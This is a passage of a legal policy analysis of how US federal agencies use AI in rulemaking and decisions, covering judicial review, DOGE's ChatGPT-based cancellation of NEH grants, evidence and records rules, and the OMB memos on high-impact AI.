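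Testing may not satisfy a judge who wants to understand the decision, as a second imagined case shows. A model used by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) predicts that pills with a certain chemical structure and certain ingredients are likely to harm children. The model has a good record, but nobody at the FDA can say why the combination would be dangerous. The agency requires extra tests for such drugs anyway. In an older case, about a forecast of beluga whale numbers in Alaska, a judge could ask whether the forecast relied on sensible assumptions about how many belugas killer whales would eat. The FDA's model has no such assumption to examine, so the judge would have to assess how engineers trained it.

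A rule is much easier to defend when agency staff can confirm the AI's finding. In the last of these examples, a model predicts that companies engaged in a certain kind of short-term lending are more likely to break Securities and Exchange Commission rules. The agency's staff check their own enforcement history and find the same pattern. They can then justify a disclosure rule on ordinary grounds, and the court does not need to review the model. This looks like the safest way to use AI in rulemaking, but it requires staff who know the field well enough to check the findings.

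### A repeal with 12 minutes of human review

In 2025 The Washington Post obtained DOGE's plan for using AI to help repeal half of all federal regulations by January 2026. Ascher and Lewis report that, under the plan, AI would automate the research, the writing and the analysis of public comments, saving 93% of the labor. The plan allowed 12 minutes of human review for each proposal and 0.01 seconds for each public comment. The large number of repeals it called for had not appeared when they wrote. Transportation Department officials also planned to have Google's Gemini draft rules in minutes or even seconds. The Department of Housing and Urban Development has used SweetREX, a DOGE tool that looks for parts of regulations that no statute requires.

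Suppose the EPA used this process to repeal the limit on fine particles. (This example ignores the Clean Air Act's own extra procedures.) If the draft's reason for repeal was that the limit was too expensive, the agency would have relied on a forbidden factor. If the draft never discussed a looser limit as an alternative to repeal, the agency would have repeated the airbag mistake. The agency would also have to address the health studies that led it to set the limit. It could not justify the repeal solely by finding that no statute required this exact limit, because an agency may have good reasons for a rule that Congress allowed but did not require.

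A capable model might avoid all these errors, but the reviewer could not tell whether it had. Nobody can read the last revision's 200-page preamble in 12 minutes, let alone compare it with the new draft. At 0.01 seconds each, reviewing the roughly 700,000 comments on that revision would have taken just under two hours.

The agency would have to consider and answer the significant comments, and the D.C. Circuit's warning about skewed staff summaries could apply to a distorted AI digest. If the AI missed a strong objection, the court would probably hear about it, because the group that raised it would be the one suing. The case is harder if the AI summarizes the comments accurately and answers them well, but no official reads the summary or the answers. The agency would still have breached the duty to deliberate as Ascher and Lewis understand it. Jones and Ünel doubt that a court would investigate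 if the rule looked sound on its face, unless something else made the judge suspicious.

Jones and Ünel also point out that in ordinary rulemaking, agencies largely settle a rule before they invite comments, and often pay contractors to read and summarize them. This weakens any argument that AI would ruin a process in which officials carefully read everything. But a contractor's staff can tell an official that a comment has changed their minds, and Ascher and Lewis fear that an AI prompted to defend a repeal may never do so. Due process already disqualifies an official with an "unalterably closed mind", although Ascher and Lewis know of no case in which a challenger has proved that an official had one.

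DOGE's use of a language model at the Department of Veterans Affairs suggests how much can go wrong. Its staff used the model to find contracts that were not "directly supporting patient care", so that the department could consider canceling them. According to Coglianese, the model's list included contracts for critical safety equipment. The employee who wrote the code said after leaving the government, "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says."

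### Reasons that are not the real reasons

An agency can avoid all four errors in its written explanation and still lose if it made up its reasons. In 2018 the Secretary of Commerce decided to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census, supposedly to help the Justice Department enforce the Voting Rights Act. The evidence showed that he had wanted the question from the start and had looked for another department to request it. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court found the stated reason "contrived" and sent the decision back, although it thought a Secretary could reasonably have chosen to ask the question.

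AI makes contrived reasons very cheap. An official who has already chosen to repeal a rule can ask a model for the best available justification and have a polished one within minutes. The census case would apply to this directly, if a challenger could prove the order of events. (Whether anyone can find out is a separate problem.)

Salem sees a similar problem when the official is honest, because the reasons a model writes may not be the ones that produced its recommendation. The comparison works less well here, because the court wants to know why the agency acted, not why the model made its recommendation. If an official reads the model's argument, checks it and is persuaded, that argument is the agency's real reason, even if the model reached its recommendation some other way. But if the official signs without reading it, the document contains reasons that nobody at the agency held.

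### The humanities grants

In April 2025 the government canceled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, that the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) had already awarded. The lawsuits that followed produced an unusually detailed record of how officials used AI. McMahon (2026) describes that use step by step in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*.

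NEH staff had first rated the grants for links to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and related themes. Justin Fox of DOGE then gave ChatGPT a short description of each grant that staff had found unrelated and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to answer yes or no, with an explanation of less than 120 characters. He did not define DEI, and neither he nor his colleague Nate Cavanaugh read the grant applications. ChatGPT answered yes for a history of the plastics industry's influence on city building codes and for a project to preserve recordings of Boston Pops concerts.

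The NEH's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, did not know that anyone had used ChatGPT. He asked DOGE to spare the grants whose explanations showed no link to DEI, but added that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh refused. DOGE staff then wrote the termination letters, typed McDonald's signature on them and sent them. McDonald let others use his name without approving anything himself, which is less than even a nominal sign-off requires.

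Colleen McMahon, a federal judge in New York, ruled against the government on May 7, 2026, on three grounds. The terminations violated the First Amendment by punishing grant holders for their presumed views and their association with the previous administration. They violated equal protection by singling out projects by race, religion, sex and other protected traits. Congress had also never given DOGE any power over NEH grants. The government appealed in July, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*.

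McMahon did not decide whether the terminations were arbitrary and capricious. Recent emergency orders from the Supreme Court had made it doubtful that an ordinary federal court could hear that claim about canceled grants, and the plaintiffs had already won everything the claim could get them. The case therefore does not settle how *State Farm* applies to an agency's use of ChatGPT. It also shows a limit of the indirect mandate, since people who lose a federal grant may have no ordinary court where they can challenge the agency's reasoning.

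McMahon held the government responsible for ChatGPT's explanations. The government denied that it had classified grants by protected traits, but the explanations often rested only on a project's focus on, say, Black or Jewish people, and Fox had adopted them and defended some under oath. According to the ruling, as quoted in Feldesman's *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants*, the use of AI "neither excuses presumptively unconstitutional conduct" nor gives the government a free hand. Feldesman, a law firm, calls this an important precedent. That may slightly overstate the weight of a trial court's ruling, which does not bind other judges and is now under appeal.

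If McMahon had reached the *State Farm* test, the terminations would very probably have failed it. Congress had told the NEH to support work on minority and tribal cultures, but DOGE treated such work as a reason to cancel grants. Nobody seems to have considered the scholars who had taken unpaid leave to do the research. The letters said that grant holders had materially failed to comply with the terms of their grants, but nobody had checked whether they had complied. McDonald later agreed that some of ChatGPT's explanations did not support cancellation.

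Most of these faults, though, were human. Fox chose the vague question, and DOGE would have lacked authority whatever tool it had used. If two interns had written the same explanations from the same short descriptions, the government would very likely have lost in the same way.

### How much judges defer

Few agencies will do as badly as DOGE did, and judges usually defer to the agency in closer cases. In a 2008 study of appeals from decisions by the EPA and the National Labor Relations Board, law professors Thomas Miles and Cass Sunstein found that courts upheld the agency about two-thirds of the time. Judges defer most when an agency makes a prediction at the edge of scientific knowledge, as the Supreme Court told them to do in *Baltimore Gas* (1983), a case about the long-term storage of nuclear waste.

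Some scholars expect courts to give AI the same deference because it is highly technical. *Machine Rulemaking* disagrees for two reasons. First, the FDA is an expert on drugs, not on machine learning, and an outside computer scientist who comments on its model may know more than the agency does. Second, the Court deferred in *Baltimore Gas* because the question was uncertain, not because the tool was complicated. If an agency uses an advanced model to find the date of a claimant's last doctor's appointment and the model gets it wrong, a judge has no reason to defer, because the correct date is in the file.

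How closely a court would review an AI-drafted repeal of a rule could depend on the agency's argument for it. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to interpret unclear statutes themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reading. In *Seven County* (2025), which concerned the environmental review of a railway in Utah, it told them to defer substantially to an agency's factual and policy choices. A judge would therefore mostly defer to an agency's argument that the old rule did more harm than good. If the agency argued instead that Congress never authorized the rule, the judge would decide that point afresh, and it would hardly matter who had written the argument.

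But judges defer on policy partly because they assume that people who know the subject have weighed the evidence. Even the fourth *State Farm* error includes an allowance for "agency expertise". An agency that had dismissed its experts and relied on a vendor's model would have a weaker claim to it. A court might not notice, though, since judges generally look at the quality of an agency's explanation rather than its staffing.

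Orbea and Froude, of the legal advocacy group Democracy Forward, argue in *Determining the Reasonableness of Regulating with AI* that courts should adjust their scrutiny to how an agency uses AI. They want closer review when Congress has left the agency a broad choice between competing values, when the AI drafts or analyzes instead of finding documents, and when rights or safety are at stake. One of their examples is a policy on where to house pregnant immigrant teenagers who arrive without their parents.

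Their first factor would change current practice the most. Agencies with broad powers usually receive more deference, but Orbea and Froude would also have them take more care when they use AI. This seems sensible, because when an agency's power is broad, no test can show that the model got the answer right. The factor would be hard to apply, though, since a judge would first have to learn what the AI did.

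### If the AI made no mistakes

Many of the legal objections to AI assume that it makes errors, such as inventing facts, agreeing too readily with its user, or overlooking half the record. These objections matter today but will weaken as models improve, and some already have. For example, Ascher and Lewis mention limits on how much text a model can take in at once, but newer models can take in far more. The leading models still sometimes produce confident falsehoods, some far more often than others. A court should care less about a model's general reliability than about its error rate on the agency's own task, which the agency would have to measure. Nevada's contract for unemployment appeals already sets a standard of this kind.

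Better models would not resolve the objection that someone has to deliberate. The Administrative Procedure Act lets an agency adopt a rule only "after consideration of" what the public has submitted, and Ascher and Lewis read this as an instruction to the people in charge. On that reading, an official who signed an AI draft without reading it would not have considered anything, even if the draft were flawless. The opposing view is that the law requires consideration by the agency as an institution. The agency may then use whatever tools do the job well, just as officials already rely, without objection, on an economist's spreadsheet without checking every cell.

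For routine decisions with a right answer, the opposing view is strong. If a tool reads medical files more accurately than staff do, a claimant gains little from having an official reread them. But accuracy cannot settle how much risk from dirty air people should have to accept, or how strictly to house a frightened teenager. For those decisions, the duty to deliberate requires that a person who answers to the public make the choice and be able to defend it, and no improvement in the model would meet that requirement.

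Courts will find this duty hard to enforce. If an AI-written rule gives good reasons and answers the main comments, Jones and Ünel are probably right that most judges will uphold it without asking whether an official did the reasoning. A challenger would need evidence that no official did. DOGE's plan would have provided some because it put the 12 minutes in writing, but a more careful agency would not record such a figure.

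## Can a court or the public find out that an AI did the work?

Most of the evidence that nobody read an AI's draft would be inside the agency, in prompts, drafts and reviewers' calendars. American law makes this material hard to get, mostly through rules that courts wrote to protect human officials.

### The Secretary on the witness stand

The Kansas City stockyard agents returned to the Supreme Court in *United States v. Morgan* (1941). The Secretary of Agriculture had issued a new order, and a lower court had let the agents' lawyers question him at length about how he had studied the record and which staff he had consulted. His answers withstood the questioning, but the Supreme Court said he should never have had to give them. Courts do not make judges testify about how they reached a decision, and Justice Felix Frankfurter thought administrators deserved the same respect.

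The 1936 *Morgan* decision requires an official to weigh the evidence, but the 1941 decision usually stops a challenger from asking whether he did. This bar is sensible because nearly every losing party would like to cross-examine the person who ruled against it, and companies with large legal budgets would do so most often. But the Court assumed that the official had done some thinking before issuing the order. If he signed an AI's findings without reading them, there was no thinking to protect, yet a challenger can rarely show this without asking him about it, which the bar usually prevents.

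### The benefit of the doubt

Judges also apply the presumption of regularity, the assumption that officials did their duty properly unless strong evidence shows otherwise. Courts ordinarily trust an agency's account of how it decided, what record it relied on and why it acted (Kranz 2025, *When Government Gets It Right*). If an agency writes that its staff considered the public comments, a judge will usually believe it.

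The main exception comes from *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971). The Secretary of Transportation had approved a highway through a Memphis park without making written findings. The Supreme Court said the trial judge could question the officials involved if there was no other way to learn their reasons. But if an agency made findings at the time of its decision, a challenger must make a "strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior" before the officials can be questioned.

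A written explanation therefore protects officials from being questioned, and agencies have other reasons to write long ones. The Administrative Procedure Act requires only a "concise general statement" of a rule's basis and purpose. Phillips and Moffa (2026), in *Regulatory History and Judicial Review*, argue that judge-made doctrines have made these statements much longer by pushing agencies to include more and more of their reasoning. If an AI drafted the statement, a document the officials did not write keeps them from having to testify.

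The bad-faith exception fits careless use of AI poorly. An official who honestly trusts the tool and signs its draft has deceived nobody, unless the draft falsely claims that staff read every comment. Challengers also often need internal documents to show bad faith, but must show bad faith to get them. In the census case, the trial judge ordered the government to produce extra material before the challengers had shown enough. The Supreme Court called the order premature but accepted it because other documents that came out later justified it, and few challengers can count on that happening. Kranz reports that courts have begun to question the federal government's stated reasons more often, which may make some judges more willing to question the reasons given in a rule's preamble.

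### Privileged drafts and missing prompts

Agencies may also withhold internal documents that were part of the debate before a decision. This privilege is meant to let staff give frank advice without worrying that it will become public. The D.C. Circuit goes further and treats such documents as outside the administrative record, so an agency need not even list what it left out.

An AI's draft of a rule looks much like a junior lawyer's draft, and an agency would probably claim the deliberative process privilege for both. The claim is weaker for the AI's draft, because the prospect of disclosure doesn't make a model's output less frank. The agency has a better claim for the prompt, which may reveal what an official was considering.

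In a 2025 lawsuit over canceled health research grants, a judge ordered the disclosure of material on AI use, granting the plaintiffs' request with the single word "Allowed" (Young, 2025, *Order on Motion to Complete the Administrative Record*). He refused to order the release of metadata, which records when someone created or edited a file, but left the plaintiffs free to seek it for claims outside the Administrative Procedure Act. Metadata might be the best available evidence of how long a reviewer spent on a draft. The order gives almost no reasons, so it offers other judges little guidance.

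The plaintiffs in the humanities grants case got much more information, largely because they had a free-speech claim. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the court found it needed internal documents to review the terminations, especially to evaluate that claim. In December 2025 it overruled the government's objections to producing DOGE material and letting the plaintiffs' lawyers question officials under oath. Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* reports that DOGE's lead investigators admitted using ChatGPT during this questioning.

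The law firm Sidley's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) adds that the government did not initially produce the material showing ChatGPT's role. Once the court had the prompts and outputs, it relied on them extensively to reconstruct the decisions. Judge McMahon could then write, as the Miami Herald reported, that there was "not a scintilla of evidence" that DOGE staff had meaningfully reviewed ChatGPT's reasons. A plaintiff with only an arbitrariness claim might have received a record with no mention of ChatGPT.

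### What an agency has to keep

An order to produce prompts helps only if the prompts still exist. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (August 21, 2026) explains which AI material counts as a federal record. Agencies may destroy federal records only under a schedule the archives has approved.

Using an AI platform does not by itself create a record under this guidance. A prompt probably becomes a record if the agency saves it in its own system and staff either circulate it or use it for official purposes, not just for personal convenience. An output probably becomes one if the agency saves it and uses it in official business. A chat stored only on ChatGPT's or Claude's servers may not count, nor may a log that an employee turns on only as a memory aid.

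If an official adopts an AI's draft of a repeal, there is a strong argument that the draft is a record, because reliance in decision-making is one of the listed factors. But the National Archives also recognizes "intermediary" records, which staff use to create a later record and may destroy once the later one exists. An early draft of a rule seems to fit that description, so an agency might lawfully delete the AI's version after saving the next one. Nobody could then compare the two to see how much the staff had changed.

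Other duties may require agencies to keep more. The guidance notes that agency policies must document how agencies formulate basic policies and decisions, and it expressly leaves evidence in lawsuits to other rules. A party that expects to be sued must generally preserve relevant evidence, and an agency can expect a lawsuit over a controversial rule from the start. But each agency is primarily responsible for deciding what counts as a record, and a document can be a federal record without entering the administrative record that a judge sees.

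A change in office routine might help as much as a change in the law. Ascher (2026), in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, recommends that officials who review an AI's output also see the prompts, mainly so that they can spot leading questions. If staff saved the prompts and passed them to a reviewer, the prompts would probably count as records under the archives' test, which would leave evidence of the review.

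### Decisions that never reach a judge

For some decisions, even a complete set of files would not help, because courts seldom review an agency's choice not to enforce the law. That rule comes from *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985). Prisoners on death row had asked the Food and Drug Administration to stop states from using drugs for lethal injections, a use the agency had not approved. The agency refused, and the Supreme Court declined to review that choice, partly because an agency must decide how to spend limited staff and money. Courts can review such a choice if a statute tells the agency when it must act.

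Suppose a consumer protection agency used AI to rank fraud complaints, and nobody read the lowest-ranked ones. A person whose complaint was ignored usually could not sue the agency, so the agency would not have to compile a record or explain its decision to a judge. The indirect mandate for human judgment therefore has almost no force here. Agencies would also be tempted to replace staff with AI for this work, because sorting complaints takes a lot of staff time and wrongly ignoring one rarely embarrasses anyone.

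### Nobody has to mention the AI

A challenger also needs a reason to look for AI. Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026) summarizes an article by Bridget Dooling, a law professor at Ohio State University. She argues that agencies do not acknowledge using AI in particular rules and that AI-written text can pass undetected. People who might challenge a rule because the agency used AI therefore don't know which rule to challenge.

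The public mostly learns general facts, such as that an agency has a certain AI tool, which don't reveal which preambles the tool wrote. Ascher notes that the Treasury Department has reported a tool that can identify regulations to rescind and draft the documents. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), which summarizes a Bloomberg report, describes an AI tool that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses to judge whether each public comment supports or opposes a proposed rule.

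Dooling accepts that the public never knew who wrote which part of a regulation, but she thinks this was tolerable while people could assume that the agency controlled the writing. Contractors had already weakened that assumption. In *Regulatory Body Shops*, Dooling and Potter warn that heavy reliance on contractors to help write rules could deplete an agency's own rulemaking staff. Dooling thinks AI undermines the assumption "completely". That may be too strong, since many agency staff surely still write or closely edit their rules. But she objects that outsiders cannot tell which rules these are, and under the presumption of regularity courts give an unread preamble the same credit as a carefully written one.

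Dooling argues in *Use Cases, Humans in the Loop, and Other Sleights of Hand* that an official with a duty to give reasons may not outsource writing them, whether to lobbyists, contractors or machines. She says that writing exposes weak arguments, and that someone who only edits a draft tends to accept its framing. Agency staff could still write for a Cabinet secretary, because the agency as a whole owes the reasons. The rule would bar officials from nominally signing off on outsourced drafts, and also from much honest editing of them. But it would not make AI drafting easier to detect, so without some form of disclosure it would mainly bind the agencies that chose to obey it.

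People can ask an agency to disclose whether it used AI on a rule while the rule is still a proposal. Ascher's *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking* describes a comment that his organization sent to the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets rules for the federal civil service. The comment asked 11 questions about a proposed rule, including whether OPM had used AI, what prompts staff had entered, what the AI had produced and how staff had checked it. Ascher relies on court decisions that require agencies to disclose the critical facts behind a proposal. He concedes that these decisions may not cover every use of AI, but thinks OPM probably had to give a reasoned response to the comment's legal arguments.

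The best-known of those decisions is *Portland Cement v. Ruckelshaus* (D.C. Circuit, 1973). Adam Crews, another legal scholar, warns against relying on it. According to Notice & Comment's *A Symposium for AI Skeptics, AI Believers, and Everyone in Between*, he expects today's judges to ask where the statute requires such disclosure, and a lawsuit over AI might lead a court to overturn *Portland Cement*. Challengers could then lose access to scientific data they can get now.

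### What the vendor keeps from the agency

Sometimes the agency cannot fully answer such questions even if it wants to. *FAR from the APA*, by James Goodwin and Arvind Salem (Notice & Comment, June 2026), traces the problem to the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for government purchases. Agencies buy most AI under Part 12, which covers commercial products and treats the government much like any other customer. An agency may ask for information about training data, model weights or audit logs, but the vendor may refuse if it does not give that information to other buyers.

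White House memos on buying AI bind agencies, not contractors, so their requirements apply to a contractor only if the agency writes them into the contract. In March 2026 the General Services Administration proposed a clause that would bind contractors directly, and the technology industry objected that it threatened intellectual property and settled contracting practice. Goodwin and Salem propose that agencies instead buy AI for rulemaking under Part 15 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which lets agencies negotiate their own terms on training and audits. They accept that this would be slower and suggest streamlining it for routine purchases.

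Their proposal would help a court learn how a model was built. It would do less to expose officials who sign off in name only, because training data cannot show whether an official read the draft. Audit logs could help show that, and agencies often have more control over these logs than they may admit. The National Archives notes that several products let users log their queries and results, and that agencies may decide to keep these logs for all their employees.

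Some of the most revealing evidence comes from an agency's own instructions to its staff. Goodwin and Salem report that the Department of Housing and Urban Development treated the recommendations of SweetREX, the DOGE tool, as presumptively correct and required staff to justify any disagreement in writing. Staff who agreed did not have to write anything. If a challenger obtained that instruction and a file showing almost no disagreements, a judge might well question how much the staff had reviewed.

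### Caputo's three proposals, tried on one rule

Caputo proposes three changes to what courts ask for. The first is a "Model and System Dossier", which an agency would add to the administrative record whenever it relied on an AI system in a rule or an individual decision. The dossier would describe the system's task, data, test results, known weaknesses and changes, name the officials responsible for it, and explain anything that a vendor refused to disclose. The second is a "material-model-change trigger", under which an agency would have to give notice and explain itself when an update significantly changed the system's outcomes, reasoning or basic design, or which people it affected. If the update in effect changed the rule, the agency would have to follow the normal procedure for amending a rule. The third is "deference to audit", under which judges would presume that the technical side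 of a decision was reasonable if the agency had met set auditing standards and an independent auditor had confirmed that it had. A challenger could still win by identifying a specific flaw.

The rule Ascher asked about, which OPM issued in February 2026, is a useful test case. It lets the government dismiss people in certain policy-related career posts without the usual procedures and appeals, and federal employee unions opposed it. Suppose, without implying that this happened, that OPM had used one model to sort the comments and another to write the preamble, and that a senior official had skimmed the result and signed it.

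Without Caputo's reforms, a union challenging the rule would see the preamble, the comments and whatever else OPM put in the record. With the dossier, it would also learn that OPM had used AI, for which tasks and with what error rates. If the first model had often misread objections from employees, the union could look for comments that OPM had failed to answer. The dossier would also have to state whether a person reviewed every output and whether reviewers used their power to depart from it. That last disclosure comes closest to exposing nominal sign-off. It works well for an agency with thousands of similar cases, because reviewers' override rates and speed can be measured. OPM issued only one rule, so an override rate could not be calculated from its single sign-off.

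The change trigger would add little here. It might show that OPM had switched models halfway through the comments, so that similar objections were sorted differently, but not whether anyone had read them. It would matter more if agencies later used a model to recommend which posts the rule should cover. An update to the model could then put thousands more people at risk of dismissal without any change to the rule's text, and the trigger would reveal that.

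Deference to audit could make the official's position safer. An auditor can test a comment-sorting model against a sample that staff have sorted by hand, but has no correct version against which to test a preamble that argues for weaker job protection. If the union sued, OPM could point to a good audit of its tools, and a busy judge might treat that as evidence that the whole process was sound. Caputo limits the presumption to the technical parts of a decision, so OPM would still have a legal duty to consider comments, but the union would need proof that OPM had breached it.

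The rule's file would provide stronger proof. If the union could compare the model's draft with the published preamble and found them nearly identical, it would have a serious argument, though a careful official may also approve a good draft unchanged. Caputo's dossier describes systems and would not necessarily contain that draft. Requiring agencies to disclose every draft would weaken the privilege and might push officials to use chatbots on their own phones.

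Caputo's other suggestions for high-stakes decisions include random audits of how officials respond to AI recommendations and a requirement that officials write their own reasons for accepting one. An official in a hurry could have the model write those reasons too. But his proposed auditors include the agencies' inspectors general, and the 1941 *Morgan* decision restrains courts, not inspectors general. A week after the signature, an inspector could ask the OPM official which objections had seemed strongest and why OPM had rejected them. Someone who had only skimmed the preamble would find that hard to answer. The obvious weakness is that the President can dismiss inspectors general, as President Trump did to more than a dozen in January 2025.

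## What do White House rules require when US agencies use AI?

The White House can obtain much of the evidence that courts rarely see, because it manages the agencies and can tell them to produce it. Its Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies' spending and management, has issued two memos on how agencies may use AI. OMB issued the first, M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), under the Biden administration. In April 2025 the Trump administration replaced it with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), which still applies.

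Both memos reserve their main safeguards for AI that could seriously affect people. The 2025 memo calls this high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is "a principal basis" for a decision with significant effects on rights, safety or access to things like jobs, loans and public services. An output is a principal basis if it in fact supplies the justification for the decision. For example, if an official rejects a loan application because an AI tool flagged it as fraudulent, the flag is a principal basis. The tool's output probably wouldn't count if it only helped the official find the applicant's tax return.

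### What the 2025 memo kept and dropped

Many of the requirements stayed in place after the change of administration. Agencies must still appoint a chief AI officer, publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses, and either apply minimum practices to the riskier uses or stop them. The most significant requirements dropped were two safeguards for the people affected, a notice and an opt-out.

| Safeguard | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
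|---|---|---|
| Testing, impact assessment and monitoring | Required | Required |
| Training for staff who operate the AI | Required, including on automation bias | Required, with no mention of automation bias |
| Human review for people who appeal | Where practicable | When appropriate |
| Notice that AI led to a decision against you | Required | Dropped |
| Choice of a human instead of the AI | Where practicable | Dropped |
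| Checks for unequal performance across demographic groups | Required | No separate duty, though assessments must cover civil rights |
| Public input | Consult affected communities | Offer a way to give feedback, where appropriate |

Under the 2024 memo, an agency that denied someone benefits because of an AI tool had to inform that person. The notice would have helped people who challenge decisions in court, because nobody otherwise has to tell them about the AI. Without it, a claimant can still appeal, but she may not know to ask whether the tool misread her file.

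The opt-out affected whether AI could replace staff, because an agency that offers a human alternative needs people who can decide a case without the tool. But OMB made large exceptions. The opt-out did not apply to AI used only to detect fraud, and a chief AI officer could waive it if it caused undue hardship or if the human alternative would be less fair. An agency that had already lost those staff might also have argued that an opt-out was no longer practicable. Keeping a manual process for a few objectors would have been expensive and might not have preserved much expertise.

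The 2025 memo also made it easier to treat a tool as low-risk. Both memos list uses that OMB presumes to be risky, such as screening job applicants. In 2024 the presumption applied to any AI that would "control or significantly influence" the outcome of a listed activity, and only the chief AI officer could lift it, after a written risk assessment. In 2025 OMB limited the presumption to AI that serves as a principal basis for the outcome. OMB also let another "appropriate agency official" lift it by notifying the chief AI officer in writing. The new list drops voting systems, emotion detection and recommendations about child custody, although OMB says the list is not exhaustive.

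*Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, describes this as a change in the test, from whether AI influences a decision to whether it is a principal basis for one. That is right about the list, but the 2024 memo's definitions already used the principal-basis test. Just Security, an online forum on law and policy, criticized the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) for reading that test narrowly under the Biden-era rules.

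### The seven minimum practices

Before an agency uses a high-impact tool, it must test the tool and write an impact assessment that covers the expected benefits, data quality, costs, and effects on privacy and civil rights. If the vendor will not share its code or data, the agency can test the tool by sending it queries and checking the answers. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the tool must review the assessment, and a named official must sign to accept the risk. The signature covers the tool as a whole, not the individual decisions staff make with it.

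Once the tool is in use, the agency must monitor it for harmful effects and changes in performance. It must also train operators to "interpret and act on the AI's output", and OMB says this training should be specific to the system. The training clause requires knowledge of the software, as did the human-review duty that New York repealed, but it doesn't require operators to know benefits law or be able to do the job without the tool.

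Agencies must also ensure "human oversight, intervention, and accountability suitable for high-impact use cases". This is the closest the memo comes to requiring human judgment, but it does not say that a person must make or approve each decision. OMB gives the example of an automatic safety mechanism that has to act too quickly to wait for someone's approval. That exception is sensible, but the word "suitable" also leaves agencies a lot of discretion in ordinary cases. An agency could argue that one supervisor watching the error rate on thousands of automated decisions is suitable oversight. Canada's directive, by contrast, expressly requires a person to make the final decision when the stakes are high.

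Under the remaining practices, people affected by AI-enabled decisions must have "timely human review and a chance to appeal any negative impacts, when appropriate", and an agency may use its existing appeals process for this. Where appropriate, users and the public must also be able to send feedback on the tool.

### How an agency can avoid the practices

The memo does not cover AI that is part of a national security system. Intelligence agencies are also exempt from the minimum practices, though OMB encourages them to follow them.

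Pilot programs are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them. OMB does not say how small or short a pilot has to be. People should be able to opt in or out when possible, and the agency should still apply the practices where practicable.

A chief AI officer may also waive a practice for a particular tool after finding in writing that following the practice would increase overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and certify every year that it is still valid.

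DHS has since given its chief AI officer a much broader power. A directive that took effect in September 2026 lets the officer waive any of its requirements, including its bans on certain uses, according to FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026). Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, said, "A rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule." Waivers must be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so OMB's conditions should still apply when DHS waives one of the seven practices. Those conditions offer less protection against a waiver of the department's ban on improper mass surveillance, because OMB's memo contains no such ban.

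The easiest way for an agency to avoid all seven practices is to find that the AI is not a principal basis for any decision. An official below the chief AI officer can make this finding, and the memo does not require the agency to renew it every year. The agency must publish a summary of its reasons, as it must for a waiver.

Agencies have used this route far more than waivers. The 2025 inventory lists 110 uses that were presumed high-impact but determined not to be, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that waivers were rare. One of the few in use covered a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that the Department of Energy did not class as high-impact.

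FedScoop found that DHS justified most of its exemptions by saying that the AI played a supportive role and was not the principal basis for a decision. But OMB wrote "a principal basis", which implies that a decision can have more than one. For example, a fraud score and an interview might both be main reasons for refusing a visa. An agency that asks whether the AI was *the* main reason will exempt more tools than the memo's wording seems to allow.

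### One batch of résumés, two kinds of review

OPM's memo of August 27, 2026, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, gives the most detailed official account of the test. OPM wants agencies to use more AI in hiring and to fill jobs within 80 days on average. OMB presumes that AI for screening job applicants is high-impact, so OPM explains when an agency can conclude that it is not.

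Suppose a federal hospital needs a pharmacy technician with a year's experience dispensing medicines. It receives 200 applications, and an AI tool proposes rejecting 120 of them for lack of experience. One of the 120 is from a former Navy hospital corpsman. His résumé doesn't mention a pharmacy, but the service record he attached shows that he dispensed medicines for 18 months.

A careful official opens every application. She uses the AI's summaries to find the relevant pages, compares the evidence with the job requirements, and records her own conclusion and the evidence for it. When she reaches the corpsman's service record, she moves him to the qualified list. In OPM's view, the tool is typically not a principal basis for a decision made this way, because the official's independent review justifies it. Once an official has documented this for the chief AI officer, the hospital does not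 have to apply the seven practices.

Suppose an official with the same tool and the same applications reads only the list of 120 names with the AI's short reasons. He sees nothing odd and approves the list, so the corpsman is rejected. OPM says the output is then a principal basis for the decision "notwithstanding the nominal review step", so the hospital must treat the tool as high-impact and apply the practices. The same is true if the official copies the AI's reasons into the file as his own without checking them against the application.

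OPM's distinction is thus almost the same as the one between independent review and nominal sign-off, and OPM calls its test "functional, not formal". The Supreme Court required less in the case about phone charges, where the agency's approval was enough.

The seven practices might have helped the corpsman. Testing could have shown that the tool misses experience gained under military job titles, and monitoring could have caught the pattern later. He would also have had a chance of human review, but he would not have been told that AI had screened him. OPM says existing ways to challenge a rejection, including those for veterans, remain open whether or not the tool is high-impact.

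The hospital would classify the tool in advance, based on a description of how staff are supposed to work, and would not reclassify it after each batch. An agency that uses OPM's model wording commits to revisiting the finding if tests or audits show that the review is not working as described. Until someone runs such an audit, hospital staff could be approving hurriedly even though the description calls for careful review, which would leave the corpsman without a real reviewer or the seven safeguards.

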